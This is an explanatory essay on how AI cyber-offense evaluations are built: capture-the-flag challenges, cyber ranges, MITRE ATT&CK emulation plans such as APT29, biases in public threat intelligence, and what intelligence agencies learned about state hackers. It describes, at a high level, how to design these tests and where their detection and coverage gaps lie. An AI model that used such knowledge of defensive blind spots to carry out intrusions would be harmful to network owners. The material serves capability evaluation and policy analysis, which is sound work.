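# Does classified knowledge of state hacking make tests of AI cyber offense more valid?

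## What does a test of AI hacking need to know about real attackers?

Governments and AI companies test whether AI models can break into computer networks. The people who build these tests learn about attackers mostly from public threat intelligence, meaning reports in which security firms, governments and researchers describe who attacked whom and how. Intelligence agencies also have unpublished knowledge of hacking by foreign states. In June 2026 the US government ordered several agencies to set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models hack. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects national security systems. Whether unpublished knowledge improves such a test depends on how the test works and where its builders have to make assumptions about real attackers.

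### How a test works

An AI cyber evaluation gives a model a goal, some tools and something to attack. A language model only produces text, so the testers use software that runs the commands it writes and feeds back the output. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a set limit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) allowed thirty commands per challenge in the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Limits have since grown a great deal.

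The simplest format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes from the testers' side. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models.) A server with a weakness holds a hidden string of characters, and the model passes if it returns the string. This format is attractive because it is trivial to grade. But the result is all or nothing, and the typical challenge has only a few Linux machines that can all see one another, which is not much like a company's network.

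A cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can try attacks safely, comes closer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The chain starts once the intruder has a foothold. One range, a simulated company, has 32 steps, and the testers count how many a model completes within 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They average several runs of each model because its progress can vary widely between attempts.

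### The vocabulary, on one small network

An accountancy firm with thirty staff might have laptops, a server that checks logins, a file server full of clients' tax records, and a contractor who maintains the printers over a remote connection.

A *technique* is one kind of action in an intrusion, such as stealing the office manager's password or moving from her laptop to the file server. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of techniques called MITRE ATT&CK, which groups them by goal, such as getting in or carrying data out. *Tradecraft* is broader. It covers the methods, tools and habits an intruder uses to get into a network, stay hidden and reach a goal. For example, an intruder might open the tax records only on weekday mornings, when the staff open them too. That habit is tradecraft, but it would not be included in a list of techniques.

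*Adversary emulation* is a test modelled on one attacker's known behaviour. Suppose a criminal gang always sends accountants a fake invoice, steals a password and then looks for payroll data. A firm's tester follows the same steps in the same order, using a script called an emulation plan, and sees whether anybody notices.

*Coverage* is how far the techniques and targets in a test match those that matter in real intrusions. If real intruders come in through contractors, a test of the firm that tries fake invoices and stolen passwords but ignores the printer contractor's connection has poor coverage. Rodriguez and colleagues argued that AI evaluations generally had gaps like this, because they focused mostly on exploiting software flaws and too little on scouting a target, evading detection and keeping a foothold.

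*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts what the AI would achieve against real targets. If the models that take over a replica of the firm would also take over most real offices like it, the replica has high predictive validity. This is hard to check because it requires permission to attack real offices. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests measure only the bare fundamentals and are very far from showing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

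A test can have either coverage or predictive validity without the other, and much of the later argument depends on this. A narrow test may forecast well if the skill it measures carries over to techniques it leaves out. A test that includes every known technique will still forecast badly if someone is guarding the real office but not the replica.

### Where knowledge of attackers enters

The builder of a replica network has to decide what it contains. Ghanem wanted Windows machines as well as Linux ones, firewalls that divide the network, false leads, and consistent clues, such as a document in one part of the network that reveals the layout of another. These choices depend on what the builder thinks intruders look for. A builder who thinks they want tax records will model the file server in detail and may leave out the printers. The decision to start the test after the break-in is similar.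 Ghanem explained that intruders have many ways to get a first foothold, so AISI preferred to study what a model does next.

Range builders usually put weaknesses in on purpose, and the chain that connects them, called the planted path, is their idea of how an intruder would move. Scoring a model by the steps it completes on that path makes the test depend even more on their idea, because a model that reaches the tax records another way may get little credit unless the testers read its logs.

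Builders can also weight techniques by importance, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, added incident data from Google's threat analysts and its security firm Mandiant, and picked out seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then identified the stages that took human attackers the most time, effort and skill, chose challenges to match, and weighted techniques by how often they occur in real attacks. But those frequencies cover only the incidents that somebody detected and recorded, so a technique that victims rarely notice gets a low weight, however often intruders use it.

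The alternative is a test with no planted attack path and no prescribed steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes an AISI range of this kind, where reaching the goal by any route counts as success.

Many ranges have had no defenders. AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alerts, so it could not say for sure how the model would do against a well-defended system. Its hardest range now runs automated protection software but still has no human security team. Ghanem calls avoiding the monitoring system "tradecraft", and said it was probably the first thing he would want to check.

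A test that includes defenders must specify what they notice. If the accountancy firm's alarm detects malicious software but not the use of a stolen password, an intruder with the password won't set it off. Whether that is realistic depends on what real offices monitor and how real intruders behave when they know they are being watched. Published reports cover intruders who got caught much better than those who didn't.

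**The danger threshold.** A score means little without a definition of what counts as dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, collects its members' definitions as of January 2026. It finds that most converge on two concerns: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Amazon's definition refers to a "moderately skilled actor", Meta's to a corporate network that follows best practice, and OpenAI's top level to novel attack strategies against hardened targets.

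Applying any of these phrases requires a view of real attackers and real defences, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies do not agree on what "best practice" security is or how much help is "significant". It also says that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which include state hackers. Microsoft is an exception, since its highest level covers a model that enables an expert, well-funded attacker to do something new against a hardened target. Most companies, then, have not set a threshold for the attackers that intelligence agencies know most about. In the United States, the NSA's director will decide which models exceed the government's own threshold. IAPS, a research institute, noted that the president's order does not specify which factors will go into that decision.

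Knowledge of real attackers can change a test's network or alarm, which may raise or lower the model's score. It can also change the threshold at which a model is rated dangerous. This doesn't affect the score, but a model previously rated safe may now be rated dangerous.

### Three meanings of "classified"

People speak of a "classified test" when they may mean any of three things.

Knowledge of the attacker may be secret. For example, an agency might have learned from its own spying that a state group gets into accountancy firms through their printer contractors, which no public report mentions. Test builders could use this knowledge in a test on an ordinary replica of an office and, if they worded the findings carefully, publish how the model did.

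The target of a test may be secret. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports on an exercise on sensitive government networks. Testers need permission to access such networks, but they can run the exercise without knowing anything secret about foreign hackers.

A government could also run a test using published techniques and an ordinary replica, but keep the results secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order that set up the US process, directs the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

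A test can involve secret knowledge of attackers, a secret target or secret results, and any one of these can occur without the others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the security architecture of AISI's hardest range. The arrangement would have allowed the reviewers to draw on secret knowledge, whether or not they did, and AISI still published its findings. Only secret knowledge of the attacker bears directly on whether secret tradecraft improves a test. A secret target may be worth testing simply because the government wants to know about that network. Hiding the results doesn't make the measurement more accurate, though it accounts for much of what outsiders lose.

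Test builders also keep challenges private because a model that has seen the solutions in its training data will score too well. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used fifty unpublished challenges from an outside company. The challenges were confidential but not classified.

A clearance is official permission to see classified information, but the holder must also have a need to know the particular information.

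### The dispute

The case for involving government agencies starts with the limits of published reports, which appear after somebody has discovered an intrusion, understood it and agreed to talk about it. A test built from these reports therefore measures whether a model can carry out known past attacks. Scale AI, which itself evaluates models, argues that government agencies have expertise no outside evaluator can replicate, and that a cybersecurity benchmark requires agencies that understand offensive operations. The public record may also shrink. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that outsiders will see less of what sophisticated attackers do with AI as those attackers leave the hosted services where companies can watch them, and that some of the remaining evidence belongs to firms that may not share it. This second argument supports using classified knowledge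 a little less than it seems to, because companies, rather than government agencies, hold some of the missing evidence.

Sceptics reply that an AI model need not copy anyone. In AISI's test without a planted path, the models received only an objective, and according to Help Net Security they devised their own techniques. If models work like that, a test that faithfully reproduces a state group's secret habits imitates the wrong attacker.

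Sceptics also object that outsiders cannot check a secret test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attack tools the government can detect. But she argues that smaller companies, academics and journalists will have no way to know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that even a model's own developers may not learn the result if they lack clearances. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off more mildly, saying that detailed public benchmarks could serve attackers as a roadmap, but total confidentiality stops customers and researchers from judging the process. Much AI testing happens outside government, and a June 2026 letter about the new process,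 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), stresses how much the United States gains from a competitive field of researchers and benchmarking organisations. Secrecy would prevent them from rerunning or criticising the government's test.

The two camps are partly arguing about different parts of the test. An AI need not copy anyone, which is a good argument against scripting its route. If the model is given only a goal, the builders don't need a list of some state group's techniques. But this is a much weaker argument for ignoring real attackers when designing the network and its defenders or setting the threshold. Somebody still has to decide whether the accountancy firm has a printer contractor, what sets off its alarm, and how good a human hacker must be before a model that matches him counts as dangerous. A builder who has only published reports will get some of these decisions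 wrong, and may be unable to find out which.

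## How is an attack rebuilt from public reports, and what is left out?

Test builders without access to classified information usually start from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intrusion techniques, so MITRE's rules about evidence limit what many tests can contain.

MITRE built the catalogue for its own exercises, years before anyone tested language models for hacking. In 2010 it set up a research environment on a live part of its corporate network. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that one team there imitated the behaviour of known attackers while another tried to detect it, and that both needed a shared list of what attackers do. The first version, from 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques sorted under nine goals, which MITRE calls tactics. Later versions added Linux, Macs, phones, cloud services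 and industrial control systems.

Entries range from general to specific. If an intruder at the accountancy firm wants passwords, that goal is a tactic. Copying them from wherever the computer stores them is a technique, copying them from a web browser is a sub-technique, and the exact tool and commands that one group used are a procedure. MITRE works mostly with techniques because they let defenders compare groups and plan defences. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that one technique may have many procedures and that knowing them all in advance is difficult.

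### What counts as evidence

MITRE relies mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also uses conference talks, blog posts, social media, published code and malware samples.

Strom and colleagues sort the evidence that attackers use a technique into four grades. "Reported" means that public sources describe its use. "Reported, non-public" means that only private sources describe its use, though public sources show that the technique exists. "Underreported" means that attackers probably use it, but the people who know this can't easily share the evidence because of how they got it. "Unreported" means that there is no evidence of its use. This last grade includes published research by red teams, the professionals whom organisations hire to attack them.

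The "underreported" grade could describe the position of an intelligence agency. MITRE judges such cases by the credibility of the source, so a hint from a credible source might be enough to get a technique into the catalogue. MITRE is stricter about who uses a technique. Everything that ATT&CK credits to a named group should have a public reference that readers can trace, and MITRE does not base threat intelligence on leaked or classified information from any company or government. ATT&CK may therefore list a technique that a state group uses without linking it to that group. A test modelled on the group's entry would miss the technique, though a test that draws on the whole catalogue might include it.

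MITRE also tells analysts not to record a technique unless the report states it or the incident could not have happened without it. This keeps out false entries, but it also leaves some of what the intruders did out of the catalogue.

Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones. In one of their worked examples, MITRE's staff considered attacks on databases through badly secured web pages. Intruders are known to get into networks this way, but when the staff asked whether intruders also do it once inside, they found few reports and no good data. Perhaps intruders rarely do it, or perhaps victims rarely notice, and the catalogue would look the same in either case.

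ATT&CK can also lag behind real attacks. Its tactics centred on stealing information until 2019, when MITRE added one for destroying or disrupting a victim's systems. By then, ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made the omission obvious.

### From reports to a script

An emulation plan turns this kind of evidence into something a tester can carry out. Planners first choose an attacker. In *Adversary Emulation Plans*, which presents early prototypes, MITRE said it would cover only groups it felt offered a "unique perspective" for measuring defences. The planners then collect what is publicly known about the group. Each plan in MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview* includes a summary of whom the group targets, how, and where possible why.

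Next, analysts extract techniques from the reports. *Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020), a MITRE training course, teaches them to look for verbs. If they read that the intruders "used email attachments", they work out what goal that served, find the matching technique and compare their result with a colleague's, because analysts don't always choose the same techniques. In the course's example, two analysts agree on three techniques and disagree about the rest.

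He also lists information that may not be useful for this purpose, including who registered the attackers' servers and standalone details of which industries they targeted. Leaving these out makes sense for a catalogue of behaviour, but someone building a replica network needs to know what kind of organisation the attackers target, and would have to return to the original reports to find out.

The planners then put the extracted techniques in order. Many reports describe what a piece of malware can do, such as take screenshots or copy files, but not the sequence in which attackers used those functions. Some of the order follows from logic, since an intruder must steal a password before using it. The planners have to guess the rest and invent any step that the intrusion needs but no report mentions. Finally, they choose tools to stand in for the attacker's own and run the plan by hand or with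 software.

### The plan for APT29

APT29, also called Cozy Bear, is a hacking group that investigators have linked to the Russian government and to the breach of the US Democratic National Committee. MITRE's *APT29 / Cozy Bear / The Dukes Emulation Plan* (2020) grew out of an evaluation of commercial security products. MITRE used published reports and publicly asked for more intelligence, and Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne responded.

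The plan splits its twenty steps into two scenarios because the group was known to work at two speeds. In the first, the attackers send malicious emails to many people, and one recipient opens the attachment. They grab files quickly, realise the victim is valuable, switch to stealthier tools and move to a second machine. The second scenario starts with a carefully targeted email. The attackers work slowly, collect passwords, take over the server that controls logins for the whole network, and send stolen data to a public cloud storage service.

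MITRE calls each of these sequences a "narrative we created". The first combines five malware families that security firms had described in separate reports. Evidence supports most of the individual actions, but the intrusion as a whole is a composite.

MITRE printed the supporting intelligence beside each step, so a reader can see how well the two match:

| Step | What the tester does | What the cited intelligence supports |
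|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disguises a program as a Word document | The group disguised a program as an image file |
| 2 | Searches for documents and media files and sends them out | The group's software stole files of types on a preset list |
| 11 | Checks whether the machine is a decoy that analysts have set up | The group's software made such checks; MITRE took the details from an uploaded sample |
| 12 | Lists the antivirus products and other software on the machine | The group's software had two commands with suggestive names, which nobody had described |
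| 16 | Finds the login server, enters it with stolen passwords and copies a key that protects the login system | The group's software could look up the current user's identifier |

Step 2 follows its source closely. Step 12 is a guess based on the names of two commands, though probably a good one. The attackers take over the network in step 16, but the citation covers only a small part of what they do there. The rest of that step has some indirect support, since MITRE cites evidence elsewhere in the plan that the group stole passwords from remote machines and forged login credentials, and in this scenario the forgery requires the stolen key. Microsoft and SentinelOne are also listed as contributors to step 16 and may have supplied the missing evidence privately, in which case readers cannot check it.

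Some of the plan's omissions are harder to see in a table. MITRE describes APT29 as distinguished by its stealth and custom-built software, but the plan replaces that software with publicly available tools that have similar functions. A security product that recognises these tools might still miss the originals. The group is also patient, and the plan represents the passage of time by having the tester restart the victim's computer at the end of each scenario. A restart can't test whether the victim would still have records of an intruder's first action if the next one came months later.

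MITRE also notes that in its smaller campaigns, APT29 modified its tools to try to avoid matching what researchers had published about the group. A plan built from published reports will therefore tend to reproduce the behaviour that the group has had most reason to abandon. The newest report in the plan's references dates from February 2019, and MITRE last updated the plan in January 2021. MITRE modestly describes the plan as suited to tests "in the spirit of" known APT29 behaviour.

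### Who writes the reports

Pennington counted the sources behind the examples in ATT&CK's entries on groups. Security vendors produced 92% of the reports, the press 5% and governments 3%. He warns analysts about several biases that result from this.

A vendor gains more attention from reporting a new group or an exotic technique than from reporting a familiar group using its usual methods, so ordinary behaviour goes unrecorded. Vendors can also report only what their sensors detect. If a vendor's product runs on laptops and servers, its analysts will learn little about an intruder who stays on the printers. The incidents vendors see most often are the kinds their customers hire them to investigate. Coverage also depends on the victim, because some victims interest the public more than others and some refuse to let anyone write about them.

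Because of these biases, a test based on the reports may include too many exotic techniques and too few ordinary ones, and omit whole classes of device. More vendor reports won't fix this, because they share the same biases. Pennington advises analysts to add other kinds of data, including their own, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with Google's incident data.

None of this shows how much any vendor misses. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) approached that question by comparing two leading sellers of paid threat intelligence. Because such sellers forbid customers to share their data with outsiders, one of the researchers worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both, analysed the data there and passed on only the totals.

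The data covered 2013 to 2018 and comprised 7,308 reports with 420,173 indicators, meaning technical traces of an attack such as a server's address or a malicious file's fingerprint. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups. For those groups, their indicators overlapped on average by 2.8% for network addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file fingerprints. The highest figure for any single group was 21%. These results rest on generous assumptions, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. In the few dozen cases where both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other.

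A small overlap between two vendors' lists suggests that both miss a great deal. Suppose that each vendor lists 500 of a group's servers and 30 appear on both lists. If the vendors had found their servers independently and at random, the standard estimate of the total would be 500 × 500 ÷ 30, or about 8,300, and together they would have seen fewer than one in eight. But real vendors don't sample at random. They have different customers, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, and they both tend to find the most conspicuous servers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The overlap therefore can't be used to calculate how many servers are missing.

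The study's discouraging result also concerns indicators, such as server addresses, while an AI test needs techniques. Attackers can replace a server far more easily than they can change how they work, so two vendors might list entirely different servers and still describe the same methods. A catalogue like ATT&CK would then lose little. It is also uncertain whether the vendors meant the same people. Bouwman and colleagues matched the vendors' names for groups with a public chart, and Strom and colleagues warn that companies' definitions of a group may overlap only in part. The study gives good reason to doubt that any one vendor sees most of a group's activity, but it does not measure how many techniques are missing.

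Customers may not push vendors to cover more threats. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. The interviewees worried less about missed threats than about wasting analysts' time on false alarms.

Agreement between vendors can also mislead if one has passed on the other's finding. MITRE counts corroboration by other sources in a report's favour, which makes sense only if the sources are independent. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) trace such borrowing by submitting program files that contain watermarked network indicators and watching where the indicators turn up as companies extract and share them.

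### Victims who cannot pay

In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at a Canadian university, found sophisticated spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, use his case to introduce an argument about which attacks security firms choose to publish. They consider public reports to be mainly advertising for paid products, so firms prefer to report dramatic attacks on organisations that might become customers. Activists and charities rarely have the money. A researcher at one such firm told them that an attack "needs to be something unique" to earn a public report. This is the novelty bias Pennington describes, and here it has a commercial motive.

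To test the argument, researchers collected all the public reports on targeted hacking that they could find from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. iGuRu (2020), a technology news site, gives the main counts. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, touched on threats to civil society, and only 22 made them the main subject. Most of the independent reports focused on civil society. The researchers also traced how firms reported three operations against civil society groups, and found selective reporting even in the case where they least expected it.

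Comparing the two sets of reports gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Independent centres such as Citizen Lab often exist to study threats to civil society, so their reports can't show what share of all attacks target civil society, and nobody knows that share. The three case studies are more persuasive because they follow what firms did with particular operations.

In the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues studied, civil society was the third most frequently targeted sector, behind government and finance. The two studies cover different vendors and subject areas, so they are not exactly comparable, but the result fits the idea that firms know about more attacks on civil society than they report publicly. If so, researchers could recover some of the missing evidence by subscribing to paid reports, without a security clearance.

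For an AI test, this omission matters most when choosing the target. A builder who relies on published reports will tend to simulate a ministry or a large company. A small charity might have no security staff and nobody checking for intruders, so an AI model that fails against the ministry could still succeed there. Secret intelligence may not fill this gap. A university group studying human rights abuses found the spyware on Abdulaziz's phone and published the finding.

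### How the gaps pass into AI tests

In 2025, MITRE used its knowledge of attackers to build OCCULT, a framework for measuring how far language models could assist offensive cyber operations. One of its tests consists of multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more than 90% of them correctly. In other tests, a model acts as the attacker in a simulated network. The multiple-choice result shows that DeepSeek-R1 had learned a lot about documented methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a system. Questions written from the public record also cannot cover techniques missing from it.

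A less obvious problem arises when a test includes defenders. According to *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025), a survey of research on the catalogue, ATT&CK's uses include modelling attackers' behaviour and detecting threats automatically. If the builders of a range use ATT&CK both to choose the intruder's techniques and to write the detection rules, the rules will match the attacks. Any technique missing from the catalogue will be missing from both, and the results will not show the gap.

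Some researchers have told AI agents to imitate named groups. AISI's 2026 range has no planted path, so the model's route does not depend on anyone's summary of past attacks. This avoids part of the problem, but the designers of such a range may still use the same public reports to choose its machines and alarms.

### Why builders use public reports anyway

Outsiders can see the weak points in the APT29 plan only because MITRE published its sources. Anyone who doubts step 16 can compare the action with the citation beside it, find the original report and propose a correction. If a secret source supported every step, the plan might be more accurate, but outsiders could not check. Secret sources can also be wrong, and fewer people could notice the errors.

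Public plans are also easy to share and repeat. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation* describes the purpose as mimicking real attackers in a "safe and repeatable manner", and its library offers full plans and smaller ones. For APT29, MITRE released setup instructions and the code for each step. *APT29 Emulation (ARCHIVED)* includes materials for running the attack by hand and an add-on for running it automatically. Two AI laboratories that run the same public test can find out whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from how each laboratory ran the test.

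The public record may also be more complete than the count of unreported incidents suggests. So many groups share techniques that Strom and colleagues advise against identifying an attacker by techniques alone. An unpublished intrusion could therefore consist largely of published techniques, used in an unfamiliar order or with unusual patience. ATT&CK also includes new techniques from published research, which MITRE adds because attackers often adopt them quickly. If most state hacking relies largely on published techniques, the catalogue mainly lacks procedures, timing and choice of target, and a longer list of techniques would add little.

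Governments also publish some of what they know. MITRE's plan for APT29 cites a US government report from December 2016 on Russian hacking, and some later advisories, which MITRE can also cite, have released information that agencies had kept secret for years. Governments produced only 3% of the reports that Pennington counted, but the number of reports is a poor measure of their value, since one advisory can describe activity that no vendor could see.

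## What do intelligence agencies know that public reports do not?

Most of what the public knows about an intrusion comes from traces the intruder left on the victim's machines. Intelligence agencies study these traces too, but they can sometimes also watch the intruder. Outsiders can't read what the agencies learn this way, but in the few cases where part of it came out through leaks, press reports or official warnings, they can check how much it added to what security firms had already published.

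### Watching from the attacker's side

Suppose the accountancy firm finds out that someone stole the office manager's password and copied the tax records. Its logs run from the intruder's first contact with the firm to his last. They can't show who told him to go after accountants, his failed attempts to break into twenty others, or the better tool he didn't use because a stolen password was enough.

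An agency might learn such things by spying on another country's hackers, a practice called fourth-party collection. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) explains how it works. Malware usually sends stolen data to a server the attackers control, sometimes through other servers, and the attackers log in to collect it. An agency that taps major internet cables can copy the data in transit, if it can get past the encryption. It then sees whom the attackers are interested in, including victims who haven't noticed the intrusion.

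The agency can also break into the attackers' server. Software hidden there could record what the attackers do whenever they log in, and copy the malware and exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) they have stored for future campaigns. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, who worked for the security firm Kaspersky, were partly reasoning about what an agency could do, but leaked documents indicate that the NSA did at least some of it. The leaked NSA presentation *Fourth Party Opportunities* lists passive interception, active break-ins, taking over or sharing other hackers' victims, and reusing those hackers' tools. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) quotes a 2011 NSA report about tapping into Chinese spying while the Chinese were collecting internal United Nations data.

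Intelligence agencies also learn about hacking from victims who report it confidentially. A power company that would never publish an account of a break-in may still let government investigators examine its network. Those investigators see the same kind of evidence a security firm would, but they can compare it across victims who hired different firms or none.

Agencies that hack also learn from their own operations. Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) quotes notes that NSA operators made during attacks in 2012, including "checking logs - we are clean". Operators know which defences worry them and when they give up. Victims rarely record attacks that intruders decided not to make, so public reports contain very little about what deters intruders.

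### The people behind the keyboard

In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the computers of Cozy Bear, the group that MITRE imitated in its APT29 plan. The two outlets cited six American and Dutch sources, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Spies Exposed Russian Hackers in US Election Meddling* (2024). AP reported that the Dutch got in during mid-2014. They kept their access for between one and two and a half years, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch security service hackers monitored Russian interference in US* (2018).

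The AIVD, a Dutch intelligence agency, watched a team of about ten hackers. It also got into a security camera and compared pictures of the people coming and going with photographs of known Russian spies. DutchNews.nl places the camera in the hackers' building, while IBTimes UK's *Dutch intelligence agency spied on and took photos of Russia-linked Cozy Bear* places it outside. The AIVD reportedly saw the group attack the US State Department, the White House and the Democratic Party. It first warned the Americans in November 2014, and *Dutch spies caught Russian hackers* (2018) says its access helped drive the group out of the State Department's computers late that year.

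The story rests on anonymous sources, and the Dutch government would not discuss it. It has some support, since *The Independent* notes that US officials told the *Washington Post* about an unnamed Western ally that had hacked the Russians' computers and office cameras. But some of the same officials may have spoken to both sets of journalists.

The access had probably ended at least a year before the public heard any of this. The press accounts are mostly about people, dates and targets, so they would add few steps to an emulation plan. But the size of the team is useful for tests of whether an AI model can replace skilled human labour. The builders of such a test need some idea of how many people an operation takes, and they could not have learned this from any victim's logs. It's unclear, though, whether the ten people were the whole group or only the ones the Dutch could see.

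Official disclosures can reveal more about how such a team works. *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware*, a 48-page advisory that the FBI and other US and allied agencies published in May 2023, describes a spying tool that Russia's security service, the FSB, began developing in late 2003. The agencies had been investigating Snake and related tools for almost twenty years. They traced Snake's daily use to an FSB site in Ryazan, where activity rose during working hours, and identified its main developers as officers there whose nicknames appeared in the code.

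The agencies had also seen some operators use Snake to its full potential, while others seemed unfamiliar with its advanced features. In some apparently rushed deployments, operators forgot to remove developers' comments from the program. The developers had chosen an encryption key far too short to be secure. These mistakes helped the agencies track Snake and manipulate its data.

The uneven skill matters for any danger threshold that compares models with state hackers. A model that matches the FSB's weaker operators may be far less skilled than its best, and a test builder who assumes every state hacker is an expert will set the wrong threshold.

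Security firms had already published a good deal about Snake, so the FBI and its partners covered older versions briefly and concentrated on a recent variant that had not been widely disclosed. Their advisory added that variant, the link to a particular FSB unit and details of the unit's staff to the public record. The intruders' behaviour inside a victim's network was much more ordinary. They typically mapped the network, collected passwords with keystroke recorders and openly available tools, and in most cases installed no further heavy malware. The advisory gives ATT&CK identifiers for these actions, so the ATT&CK catalogue already covered them.

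That fits the suggestion that the public record mainly lacks procedures, timing and choice of target. But it is only moderate evidence, because the agencies chose what to release and may have withheld whatever did not fit the catalogue.

The agencies also had a reason to delay publishing what they knew. After security firms wrote about Snake, the FSB changed it to make it harder to detect. An agency that publishes what it knows may therefore lose track of the attacker. The advisory came out on the day the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disabled Snake on infected American computers, so the agencies were disclosing secret information they had just used.

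### Groups that nobody else had described

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, published a collection of stolen NSA hacking tools. It included scripts that NSA operators ran on machines they had broken into, to check whether other countries' hackers were already there. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes the scripts and Territorial Dispute, the NSA team behind them. The NSA reportedly set up the team after hackers believed to be Chinese stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter in 2007.

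The files date from about 2013 and refer to at least 45 operations under the labels Sig1, Sig2 and so on. Researchers led by Boldizsár Bencsáth at CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian university laboratory, spent a year trying to match these labels with publicly known groups by comparing the file names and other traces in each signature with known malware. The NSA numbered its signatures in the order it wrote them, so the researchers could also estimate when it had added each one and whether that was before the group became publicly known.

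The NSA was probably ahead of public researchers in one case. Sig25, one entry on the NSA's list, appears to refer to Dark Hotel, a group believed to be South Korean that spies on executives and governments, mostly in Asia. Some of its tools may have been on the agency's list as early as 2011, while other researchers took roughly three more years to find them. The same comparison isn't possible for most of the list, because Bencsáth's team identified only a handful of groups definitively and made plausible guesses about many others.

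Some of the guesses were wrong. Researchers had matched Sig37 with a Chinese group, but in Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020), Guerrero-Saade concluded that it referred to an operation nobody had described, which he called Nazar. The malware contained material in Farsi, and SecurityWeek reported that its activity centred on 2010 to 2013 and might go back to 2008. If Guerrero-Saade was right, the NSA could recognise this operation at least seven years before the public knew of it, and the public might never have known without the leak.

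The leaked files also contain a list of drivers, low-level programs that operators might come across on a target machine. The entry for one of them, fast16, reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS's *fast16* identified this file in 2026 as a 2005 driver from a sabotage program that slightly altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics calculations. A copy of the program that carries the driver had been on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, for nearly a decade, and almost no antivirus product flagged it.

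The 21 years between the driver's creation and a public explanation is the longest delay in any of these cases, but it isn't straightforward evidence of the NSA's skill at finding foreign hackers. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* mentions evidence that the United States may have developed fast16 itself. The list of 45 signatures doesn't describe 45 foreign adversaries either. CrySyS Lab believes that one signature refers to Stuxnet, the program used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. The Intercept's sources say the NSA added that signature in 2010, when Stuxnet had begun to spread out of control.

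The NSA's scripts also contain little about each group. Most looked for two to five traces per group, while private researchers can collect dozens or hundreds. An intelligence official told The Intercept that a few good traces are enough to recognise a group. That is true, but predicting what an intruder will do next requires far more knowledge. The agency may have kept fuller records elsewhere. It told the operators who ran the scripts little about what they were looking for, and experts quoted by SecurityWeek speculated that it also kept the signatures short to limit what operators knew. Many of an agency's own staff may therefore lack access to its knowledge, because they have clearances but no need to know.

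The warnings in the scripts reveal more about how a careful intruder behaves than the signatures do. Operators had to pull back if they found one unfamiliar file and seek help at once if they found another. The NSA worried that rival hackers might steal its tools, or that noisy ones might attract investigators who would find the NSA too. Skilled state hackers may therefore abandon a machine they have already taken over. AI tests that count completed steps would record this as a failure.

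### What confidential victims revealed

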